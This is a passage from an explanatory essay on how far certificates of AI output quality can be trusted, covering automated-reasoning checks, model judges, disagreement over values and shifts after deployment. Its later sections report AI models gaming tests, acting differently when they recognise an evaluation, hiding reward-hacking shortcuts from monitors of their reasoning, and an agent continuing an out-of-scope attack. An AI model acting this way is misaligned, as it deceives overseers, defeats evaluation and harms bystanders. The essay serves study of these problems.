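The figure could be above 99% in practice, because a third of the answers in the test were wrong and a good assistant makes fewer mistakes. If the housing assistant gave 1,000 replies and 95% were right, then at the rates in the table the service would approve about 142 of the 950 correct replies and one of the 50 wrong ones, so more than 99% of its approvals would be right. This assumes that real mistakes are as easy to catch as the ones AWS created, which An and colleagues warn may not be true.

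AWS's two promises are compatible because the rigorous guarantee covers the step from formulas to verdict, while the 99% figure describes the whole process, including the translation. Buliani and colleagues explain in *Prove It, Part 2* that AWS states a percentage because language models do the translating.

### What happens to the unconfirmed replies

An and colleagues do not count an unconfirmed answer as a failure, because the assistant can use the solver's feedback to rewrite it. With policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. But every rewrite gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If a wrong answer had a 1.8% chance of passing each time, as in the main test, and the attempts were independent, about one in six would pass within ten attempts. AWS's service did fairly well in a test with up to ten rewrites. It approved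 an answer to only one of 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents, while three of four rival methods approved answers to all 14.

Having people correct the rules also helps. For Ryanair's policy, it raised the correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut the wrong answers approved from two to none out of 18. AWS reports the absence of wrong approvals as 100% soundness, but with only 18 wrong answers in the test, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence. The people correcting the rules had also already seen the results of some of the tests.

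The unconfirmed replies also reduce the savings from checking. *Prove It, Part 2* estimates that checking 100,000 replies a month costs $13.60, while paying people to review them all costs $80,000. If 54% were still unconfirmed after rewriting and people reviewed those, the review would cost about $43,000. That is a worthwhile saving, but people would still have to review most of the replies.

### Advice that breaks no rule

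The deposit cap suits this kind of check because it only requires comparing two numbers. AWS says that automated reasoning "isn't suitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment", which would include deciding whether the advice was fair to the tenant.

Suppose the developer adds two rules: landlords may deduct the cost of damage, and they may not deduct for ordinary wear. The tenant asks about her worn carpet, and the assistant replies, "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage." If the translators treat this as an answer to her question, it means that the landlord may deduct for a worn carpet, and the verdict is INVALID. If they treat it as a general statement about damage, it repeats one of the rules, and the verdict is VALID. The solver is correct in both cases, but the translators have to decide what the reply conveys, which is what the two housing lawyers disagreed about.

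The developer could replace "fair" with rules about what a reply must contain, such as requiring every reply about deductions to mention ordinary wear and the free service that settles disputes. The assistant could then write: "Ordinary wear does not count as damage, and a free service can settle disputes. This can take months, though, and your next landlord may want a reference from this one." This reply follows both rules and every sentence in it may be true, but it could easily lead a nervous tenant to let the landlord keep her money. The developer could forbid any mention of delays or references, but a fair adviser would sometimes mention them. A validation service can certify that replies follow the two rules, and it should list those rules on the certificate instead of describing the advice as fair.

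### Certificates that list their assumptions

In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) proposes certificates that make the limits of a proof explicit. Each one includes a proof in Lean and a list of the assumptions the proof depends on. The language model is outside what Koomullil calls the trust boundary, and the proofs cover only calculations on its output after software has converted that output to a structured form. For a legal brief, the system could prove that, given another model's ratings, the contradicted claims stay below a set limit, but it would not try to prove that the brief is sound.

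Five of the assumptions cannot be removed by any proof. They include the assumptions that a model correctly divided the answer into claims, that it correctly judged whether the documents support or contradict each claim, and that rewordings of a question keep its meaning. A similar list for AWS's check would include "the rules express the policy" and "the reply was translated correctly". A buyer who saw those two lines beside every VALID result would know what to ask a lawyer to check.

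In one of Koomullil's tests, the system blocked every answer that contained a deliberately inserted contradiction, and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the good answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block at least 26.6% of good answers to catch as many contradictions. Koomullil had revised the hypotheses over several versions of this test, which makes the success less impressive. In another test, the system checked an AI agent's actions on a set of files. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands, but Koomullil's target was 95%. The other unsafe actions got through because the written conditions did not cover them. Koomullil does not intend the method for creative writing or open-ended generation, which rules out much of what people ask a general assistant to do.

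### Claims made for "provable" answers

Sales material tends to leave out the conditions. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) tells start-ups that when automated reasoning finds an output valid, "There is no confidence interval." That is true of the solver, but a customer who submits English also depends on the translators, whose error rate has to be measured. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Cook, who works at AWS, says that the product lets customers "prove correctness for their own AI outputs", but they can prove only that a translated claim follows from translated rules.

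Investors are backing similar promises. *Scaled Cognition raises $100M led by Khosla* (Dina, 2026) reports that the start-up raised the money to build AI that does not hallucinate, or make things up. The funding shows demand for such a product, but it is not evidence that the product works.

AWS's newest service, Greenlight, applies automated reasoning to AI agents. AWS says the service proves that an agent's policies hold on every path through the code (Faye, 2026, *AWS executives*). Actions are easier to control than sentences, provided that a monitor can see and stop each action. AWS's example is an airline that rebooks 100,000 passengers a day. Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded, then proved that the rule holds. To know what the proof guarantees, the airline would have to check how the rule defines "stranded", and whether the definition includes a passenger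 whose new flight leaves in three days.

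## Whether "ethical" can be specified and judged

Defining "ethical" for a certificate is a larger version of the airline's problem with "stranded", and it can go wrong in three ways. People may disagree about what is right, they may agree on a principle but find no exact wording for it, or the judge may misapply good wording.

Any of these could explain why two housing lawyers disagree about the carpet reply. One may think an assistant only has to avoid false statements, while the other thinks it must also tell the tenant the fact that would save her money. Both may want her to have that fact but interpret "not misleading" differently. Or one may have read the reply too quickly. More careful judges would make fewer mistakes of that last kind, but they could still disagree about what the assistant should tell her.

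### Whose values count

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts according to human intentions or values. Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that this target is not well defined. Values differ between people and conflict, so somebody has to choose among them. People's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. Values also change over time, and AI may help to change them. For example, if tenants get used to an assistant that favours landlords, they may come to find its advice fair. The assistant would then match their values better without having improved.

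Even a narrow goal such as removing bias requires someone to decide which associations to remove. Großmann cites a method that removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a model's representation of words but keeps the one between "queen" and "female", a distinction most people would accept.

Großmann also objects to inferring misalignment from bad results. If an AI system in 2000 had invented the design behind today's language models, people would reasonably have called it aligned. If those models later caused severe harm, anyone judging only by results would have to call the same system misaligned. Courts judge negligence by what was knowable at the time, and Großmann wants alignment assessed the same way, against a target fixed in advance.

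Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, expect people to keep disagreeing about values, so they look for a target for AI behavior that people could accept despite their disagreements. They reject both "do what the user intends" and "be helpful, honest and harmless" as incomplete, and because neither justifies an AI system's conduct to the people it affects, such as a tenant whose landlord follows an assistant's advice. They propose using whatever principles come out of a fair process. Gabriel's earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), had already set the aim of finding fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than identifying the true moral principles.

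In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested one such process in five studies with 2,508 participants. Some participants knew which position they would occupy when they chose a principle for an AI system, and others didn't. Those who didn't know more often chose a principle that prioritizes the worst-off, and more often stood by it on reflection. The developer of a housing assistant could copy the method by having people choose the assistant's rules before they learn whether they will play landlord or tenant.

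Großmann replies that this moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but the move can still help, because people who disagree about rent control often accept the result of the same election. An outsider can also check who took part and how they voted more easily than whether a value is correct. However, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that agreement on procedure does not remove the other sources of misalignment, and a developer could implement fairly chosen rules badly.

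The two positions support different certificates. On Großmann's view, the housing service could write, "The developer fixed these twelve rules on 1 March, and version 4 broke them in fewer than one in a thousand sampled replies," but it could not call the assistant aligned with human values. On Gabriel and Keeling's view, it could add that a panel of tenants and landlords chose the rules by a published procedure, and that the assistant is aligned with those rules to the extent measured. A landlord who was outvoted may still think the rules are unjust. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* would give such people a way to object. It compares AI systems to unelected officials, whose decisions people tend to accept if elected bodies oversee the officials and the officials can give reasons that others can contest.

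### Agreed principles that resist exact wording

After a panel chooses the principles "be helpful to the user" and "be fair to both sides", somebody still has to decide how they apply when a landlord asks for the most intimidating letter the law allows. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles never settle such cases on their own, so any system that relies on them also relies on judgment.

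OpenAI publishes a long specification of how its models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the then-current version. All five broke the specification 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where models gave very different responses as in other scenarios. In many of these high-disagreement scenarios, two of the specification's principles conflicted, so a model could hardly satisfy one without breaking the other. In others of these, models took very different approaches and every response passed, so the specification did not distinguish the better responses.

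People who label replies for training fill these gaps with their own preferences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this latitude "alignment discretion" and compares it to the discretion of judges. Unlike labellers, judges publish their reasons. If nobody examines how labellers use their discretion, a list of admirable principles can create a false sense of ethical compliance, which the paper calls "alignment-washing".

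### Provable copyright protection

Even a precise definition can fail to capture the norm it stands for. Copyright is a good test because it is fairly clear that a model should not reproduce somebody's novel from its training data.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compared the model with a "safe" model that had never had access to the protected work *C*. Their model counts as *k*-near access-free if its output distribution stays within *k* bits of the safe model's for every prompt. Under the stricter of their two main measures of distance, it follows that

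P(output resembles *C*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × P<sub>safe</sub>(output resembles *C*).

A model that has never seen a novel is extremely unlikely to reproduce a page of it. If that chance is one in 10<sup>60</sup> and *k* is 10, the protected model's chance is at most 1,024 times as large, which is still negligible. Vyas and colleagues warned that their work "does not (and cannot) guarantee the absence of copyright infringement in all settings".

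*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can meet this definition and still let users copy its training data word for word. Because the limit applies to each prompt separately, a model can reveal a little of the data in every reply without exceeding *k*, and a user who sends enough prompts can put together the whole dataset. The paper also shows that the main algorithm from 2023 can fail on a single prompt. With a training method built for the proof, a user who describes only a book's ideas, which copyright does not protect, gets the book's full text. The algorithm's value of *k* for that prompt is so large that the limit gives no meaningful protection.

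These are constructed examples, and Cohen accepts that the definition may give useful protection in many natural settings. But Cohen also reports the legal objection that copying a work from one source is just as much an infringement even if you might have copied it from another. Better engineering would not answer that objection.

A newer system, described in *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness at its ordinary settings. It combines a strong model with a small one trained only on openly licensed text. The software limits how far the mixture can depart from the small model at each token, and He and colleagues proved that the total departure stays within a budget. In tests, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the two models.

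Vijayavallabh (2026), in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, asked what the budget rules out. The small model would write a typical 50-token protected passage with a probability of about *e*<sup>−160</sup>, so a system needs a budget of 160 to become certain to write it. The setting that He and colleagues used allows 3 per token, or 600 for a 200-token reply. The budget was large enough to permit all 758 protected passages that Vijayavallabh tested. The system stayed within its budget in over 100,000 runs, so the arithmetic was not at fault. The system also copied less, but the evidence for that comes from the tests, not the certificate.

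Vijayavallabh also proved a stronger guarantee. If the small model writes 64 drafts and any rule picks one, no passage becomes more than 64 times as likely as it was in a single draft, so the probability of producing the typical protected passage stays below one in 10<sup>67</sup>. The drawback is that the strong model writes none of the text.

### How often people agree

Even if the developer has chosen its rules and worded them well, somebody still has to apply them to replies. *DisaBench* (2026) measured how well people agree on harm to disabled people. Two annotators disagreed on 143 of 525 cases, or 27%. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping and lowest on replies that express pity, where it scored 0.09 on a scale from 0 (the agreement expected by chance) to 1 (perfect agreement).

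Disagreement on this scale can greatly change a certificate's result. If a service counts the disputed cases as harmful, the failure rate it reports will be 27 percentage points higher than if it counts them as harmless. If it leaves them out, its result will cover only the cases that are easy to judge.

The four annotators in *DisaBench* ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, although one annotator's typical score for a prompt was 2 and another's was 4. If housing lawyers behave similarly, a validation service could say with some confidence that misstating the law is worse than failing to mention a dispute service, but it would struggle to say what share of replies is unacceptable.

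Careless reading does not explain all of this disagreement. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate 150 prompts. They chose prompts that people were likely to disagree about, so their results do not show how common disagreement is in ordinary use. But software predicted the ratings significantly better when it took account of who was rating, which would not have helped if the differences were only random mistakes. Hiring more raters therefore gives a more precise estimate of the average rater's view, but a different group of raters could have a different average.

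### How often model judges agree

Language models are much cheaper judges than lawyers, but they also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, three frontier models judged whether responses complied with OpenAI's specification. The models agreed only moderately and interpreted some of the specification's principles in fundamentally different ways. Automatic judges can also disagree with people, as Chaudhary and colleagues' bias detector did in about a quarter of cases.

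A model can also give different verdicts on the same answer. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, a school algebra problem and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They ran 50 separate checks on each of 100 answers. The model approved correct answers 73% of the time and wrong ones 21% of the time. If every correct answer was equally likely to pass, two checks of the same correct answer would agree only about 60% of the time. Current models would do far better at this algebra, but judging whether a reply misleads is harder to do consistently than checking an answer to a question with one right answer.

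### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If we know how often a judge is wrong, we can correct for it. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. If *p* is the true rate of harm, the flags come from two sources:

flag rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

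The formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language models. Suppose a judge flags 80% of misleading housing replies and passes 97% of good ones. If 2% of replies are misleading, the judge will flag about 4.5% of all replies, more than twice the true rate. If 30% are misleading, it will flag about 26%, too few. The formula recovers the true rate in both cases.

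To measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some of the same replies as the judge. The number of replies they label limits the precision of the result, however many more the judge labels. For a judge that approves 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

They also assume that the human labellers agree, or settle their disagreements by a rule fixed in advance, and they treat the resulting labels as correct. The correction can therefore estimate what the housing lawyers would have said if they had read every reply, but not whether the lawyers would have been right.

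The formula becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero, which happens when the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs almost equally often. The Mistral and Phi judges that accepted nearly all correct translations and nearly all wrong ones come close to this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a test on biology questions in which a judge was almost useless for one of the two models being compared. Several correction methods then ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. A service that measured its judge on version 4 of the assistant should measure it again on version 5 before using it to compare the two versions.

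### Ten harmful replies in a million

Rare harms need an extraordinarily good judge. Suppose the assistant gives a million replies, of which 10 are truly harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. On average, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A service that reported the raw flag rate would estimate the rate of harm at about 1,010 per million, a hundred times too high.

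The formula gives the correct answer of 10 per million only if the service knows the specificity almost exactly. If it assumes a specificity of 99.91%, it will calculate 115 per million, and if it assumes 99.89%, it will get a negative rate. To estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, people would have to label about 380,000 harmless replies. Even then, chance alone could easily raise or lower the number of false flags by 60, which is six times the number of harmful replies.

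A better plan is to have lawyers read everything the judge flags, which takes about 17 hours at a minute per reply. They would find 9 or 10 harmful replies, and dividing that number by the judge's sensitivity gives an estimate close to 10. The false flags would still take time to read, but they would no longer distort the estimate, provided the lawyers are careful. If the lawyers wrongly confirmed even 1% of the false flags, they would double the count.

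### Harm that the judge cannot see

This plan still depends on the sensitivity, and so does any bound from a clean sample. If a judge flags nothing in *n* replies, the usual limit of about 3/*n* applies to the flag rate. The limit on harm is

3 / (*n* × sensitivity).

The limit is about 3.2/*n* for a judge that catches 95% of harmful replies and 30/*n* for one that catches 10%. There is no limit for a judge that catches none, because it would flag nothing whether all or none of the replies were harmful.

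A high average can hide such a blind spot. Suppose lawyers test the judge on 100 bad replies, of which 95 misstate the law and 5 leave out something the tenant needed, like the reply about the carpet. The judge catches every misstatement but no omissions, so its sensitivity is 95%. If the assistant never misstates the law but leaves out something important in a third of its replies, the judge will flag none of them, and the service will report a tiny failure rate with no apparent error in its arithmetic.

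The service should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each kind of harm and name those kinds on the certificate. The certificate then covers only the kinds it names, much as the toxicity proofs covered only hate speech resembling their chosen examples. People also have to read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, to look for kinds of harm that nobody has listed. If they read 3,000 and find nothing wrong, they can put an upper limit of about one in a thousand on the rate of such harm among passed replies, as long as they would recognise it.

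### When more judges help

If one judge is unreliable, a service could use several. Watts and Sokol propose a method in which a model writes a reply and several checkers vote on it. If too few approve, the model writes a new one. The checkers are copies of one model, so their votes differ only because models choose words partly at random.

They tested it on two tasks with six checkers. In the algebra task, a user insists on a wrong answer and the model may give in. In the other, a user tries to trick a customer service bot into revealing a password. Watts and Sokol predicted the results in two ways. The simpler prediction treats all bad replies as equally likely to fool a checker, and the more careful one allows some to be more convincing than others.

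| Task | Bad replies without checkers | Bad replies with six checkers | Simpler prediction | More careful prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 62% | 15.6% | 15.5% | 17.2% |
| Password | 22% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 4.2% |

(The paper gives the threshold as four approvals, but its simpler predictions match its own formula only with a threshold of three.)

Voting clearly helped, but the two predictions diverge as the number of checkers grows. In the password task, cutting the failure rate by another factor of ten takes about 3.5 times the resources needed to write one unchecked reply under the simpler assumption, and 13.4 times under the more careful one. The difference comes from bad replies that many checkers wrongly accept.

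Adding more checkers does not remove mistakes that they share. Suppose each checker has an 18% chance of wrongly approving any bad reply, and the checkers' mistakes are independent. A panel of 60 that requires 30 approvals will then let through fewer than one bad reply in a million. Now suppose instead that one bad reply in five convinces 90% of checkers and the other four convince none. A single checker still approves 18% of bad replies, but the panel will let through almost exactly one in five.

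Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can be made as low as anyone likes if the reply that checkers approve most often is safe. As the panel grows and its threshold rises in step, the system gives that reply more and more often, until it gives almost no other. The same happens if the reply is bad. If checkers approve "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage" more often than any longer answer, a system with a bigger panel will send it to more tenants. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that, with so many possible replies, nobody can entirely guarantee that the one approved most often is safe.

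Judges with different weaknesses are more useful than extra copies of one judge. A second model from another company may catch some of what the first one misses, though the two may have learned the same mistakes from similar data. A tenancy adviser who has handled deposit disputes may notice an omission that every model overlooks. The service can check how much the judges' weaknesses overlap by having all of them label the same bad replies and counting how often they miss the same ones.

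Watts and Sokol estimate that a reply checked to a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked reply in the algebra task and 160 times as much in the password task. They based these estimates on samples of 100 and 50 replies. A convincing bad reply that the model writes once in a thousand attempts would probably not appear in either sample, and it alone could raise the true failure rate far above one in a trillion.

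## Whether test results hold once the model is in use

Suppose the housing lawyers found no misstatement of the deposit cap in 2,995 replies, and the service certified that version 4 misstates it in fewer than one reply in a thousand on questions like last spring's. Tenants will rely on the assistant in the autumn, and the certificate helps them only if their replies come from the same source as the ones the lawyers read. People who measure failure rates state this condition as an assumption. Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that open-ended use generally defeats certification, even when everyone agrees on the target.

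### A different mix of questions

A failure rate is an average over different kinds of question. If kind *i* makes up a share *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of all questions and the assistant fails on it at a rate *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, the overall rate is

*p* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The overall rate can therefore change even if the assistant answers each kind of question exactly as well as before. In an invented example, version 4 nearly always gets the cap right when a tenant gives a monthly rent, but sometimes makes a mistake converting a weekly one. In September students arrive, many of whom pay by the week, so the assistant gets a larger share of its answers wrong.

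| Rent in the question | Failure rate | Share of questions in spring | Share in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.01% | 99% | 80% |
| Weekly | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.03%** | **0.41%** |

The certificate was correct in spring, but by September the failure rate was four times the certified limit. The rate passes the limit once about 4.5% of questions involve weekly rents. A larger spring sample would only have measured the spring rate more precisely.

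The service could have certified each kind of question separately. If the failure rate is below one in a thousand for every kind, it is also below that for any mix of them. This requires about 3,000 clean replies for each kind, but the spring sample contained only about 30 questions with weekly rents. There was a better than even chance that the model would answer all of those without a mistake, so the lawyers could easily have missed the fault.

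A weaker guarantee doesn't need separate samples. If no question becomes more than *c* times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can rise at most *c*-fold. Weekly rents became 20 times as common, so the certified limit rises from 0.1% to 2%. The new limit still holds in September, but it is too loose to be much use to a tenant. Neither method covers a kind of question that the test left out.

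### Users who want the model to fail

Some users, unlike tenants, choose their questions to get a bad reply. A fraudster might pose as a landlord and ask the assistant for a message persuading people to pay a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist.

Amer and colleagues give a lower limit on the damage from such users. Let α be the share of uses that are hostile, σ the probability that a hostile user gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that such an output causes. Successful attacks then make up a share ασ of all uses, and each costs at least λ. As long as no use has a negative loss, which could offset the others,

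expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ.

If one conversation in a thousand is hostile, one hostile user in five succeeds, and each success costs a victim £1,800, the expected loss is at least 36p per conversation, or £360,000 over a million conversations. This minimum does not depend on the guard's average error in ordinary use, so it would be the same even if ordinary tenants never got a bad reply. Even if we count the frauds as failures, they affect only two conversations in 10,000, so a certificate that promised fewer than one failure in a thousand would still be true.

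Making the assistant more accurate for tenants does not reduce this loss. To reduce it, the developer has to deter hostile users, stop more of them, or limit the harm each successful one does. A sound guard would reduce σ to zero, but it would have to block every message that could help a fraudster, including many that honest landlords need.

Amer and colleagues say their three quantities are assumptions, so someone has to estimate them. A service could hire people to attack the assistant. If 60 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 5%, but only for attackers with the same skills, methods and time. Even a fraudster who succeeds in only 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Attackers also tell each other what works, so σ can rise quickly without any change to the model.

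When no guard can enforce a policy exactly, Amer and colleagues want the policy to specify which errors it tolerates and at what rate, under what use and against which adversary. It should also name who reviews the cases the guard gets wrong. By that standard, "fewer than one in a thousand" is incomplete unless the certificate also describes the attackers it covers or states that it covers none.

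### Models that recognise tests

Confidence bounds also assume that a model answers testers as it answers everyone else. When the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

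If a model behaves differently when it identifies a prompt as a likely test, a larger sample only measures its test behavior more precisely. Suppose version 4 had identified the prompt as a likely test for 96% of the lawyers' 2,995 clean replies. Only about 120 replies would then show how it answers otherwise, and 120 clean replies support a bound of 2.5%, which is 25 times the certificate's. This count is harsh, because a model can identify a likely test and still answer as usual. A question about a deposit also looks less like a test than many safety scenarios do.

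Researchers know less about how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour than about how often models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) draws on the company's audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

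A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a built-in temptation to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

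Models that recognize a test don't always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use.

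The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because peralice's sentence told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. Given both studies, a service can't apply a standard correction to its test results, because the error may go in either direction and differs between models, even between neighbouring versions of one model.

Models can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour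 in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks nobody real is involved. A failed test therefore keeps most of its value as evidence, although a clean result is less reliable if the model recognises tests.

Testers can make tests more like ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) recommends rewriting test prompts in the style of real ones, varying their format and adding control prompts. It also found that six ways of measuring awareness barely agreed with one another, so a low score on one is weak evidence that a model cannot recognise tests. The housing service can make its tests realistic more easily than most, because it can replay tenants' past questions, with their permission, through the same system they use.

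### Training against the checker

If a service returns verdicts through an API, the developer could save them and train the assistant by rewarding replies that pass. Some of the resulting improvement would be real, but the assistant might also learn to make mistakes that the judge doesn't notice.

Google reported an accident of this kind in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. (A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended.) Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the company's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

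- Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a great improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Google took these figures from one small run outside any production model, so other developers can expect the same kind of effect but not the same percentages.

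The housing developer could run into this problem without anyone intending it. Suppose that out of every 1,000 replies, version 4 misstates the law in 80 and leaves out something important in 20. The judge catches every misstatement and no omissions, so its sensitivity is 80%. The developer trains version 5 on the judge's verdicts. Version 5 misstates the law in only 5 replies per 1,000, but it has learned to say less and leaves out something important in 45.

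Version 5 is better, with 50 bad replies per 1,000 instead of 100. But the judge now flags only 5 of them, and a service that still assumes a sensitivity of 80% will estimate about 6. The correction for the judge's mistakes was accurate for version 4, but training on the verdicts made it wrong by a factor of eight, because most of the remaining faults are of a kind the judge misses.

Großmann cites experiments in which optimising a stand-in for the real goal improved results at first, but optimising it harder made them worse. A moderate amount of such training may therefore help before further training does harm, and the developer can't tell from the judge's scores when to stop.

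Choosing between versions can make test results misleading in the same way that training can. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions that each misstate the cap in one reply in a thousand, and tests each on 2,995 replies. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one of the 20 gets one is 64%. If the developer reports only that version, its certificate looks as good as one obtained honestly.

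If a service sells everyday verdicts and certificates from the same judge, the verdicts will gradually make the certificates less reliable. The service can protect its certificates by using separate judges and questions for them, and by never returning verdicts on the certificate questions. It should also record every attempt, including failed ones, and have people remeasure the judge's sensitivity after each round of training.

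### Agents that copy one another

A certificate for one agent may not hold when several work together. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a study in which pressure to conform could lead a whole population of agents to take the opposite of each agent's default position. In another study, private conversations could lead agents with a shared goal to pursue conflicting goals, even though nobody had told them to collude, and when this happened the group did worse. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do it.

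Suppose the housing developer has ten agents check draft replies against the statute, and each one, when working alone, cheats in 1% of jobs by marking a reply as checked without opening the statute. If they work separately, at least one will cheat in about 10% of jobs. If the other nine see that it wasn't caught and half of them copy it, the average agent will cheat in about 5% of jobs, five times the certified rate. The figure of one half is invented, and the developer would have to measure the real share for its own team.

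Something similar happened in practice during the attack on Hugging Face, when one OpenAI agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Großmann, who quotes this, also describes a study of agents trained to follow the principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude. Organisations of these agents met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. Elsewhere, changing the order in which agents interacted altered the group's decisions, even though the models and prompts stayed the same.

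Großmann admits that none of these studies shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies still give a validation service good reason to test the whole team of agents in the arrangement the developer will use. The same applies to a panel of model judges, and the judges should not see each other's votes.

### New versions, instructions and tools

Developers also change the system themselves. Each new version is a different model, and the version number is a poor guide to how much has changed. In peralice's experiment, without the added sentence, Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. The newer version did better, but nobody could have predicted its rate from the older version's.

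Customers can also change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary fine-tuning turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. In other examples, the fine-tuned model's replies became incoherent, and the automatic judge's verdicts on them were unreliable. A service that re-tests a fine-tuned model may have to re-test its judge as well.

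A new system prompt can change every reply without changing the model, and even an instruction about style can make the advice misleading. Suppose the developer adds "Keep answers under 30 words" because tenants complain about long ones. The assistant used to write that landlords may deduct the cost of damage but not of ordinary wear. It now tends to leave out the second part.

When an assistant gets new tools, it can receive prompts and produce outputs that no tester sampled. If it can read web pages, a stranger can plant instructions in one of them. If it can send email, a wrong figure that would once have misinformed the person asking can go to a tenant in a demand for £2,000. The rate of wrong figures may not have changed, but each one now does more harm. The old certificate also doesn't cover whether the assistant sends messages to the right people.

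A certificate can become false even when the system does not change. If the legislature cuts the cap from two months' rent to one, an assistant that still states the old cap will be wrong every time, although the lawyers approved those same replies.

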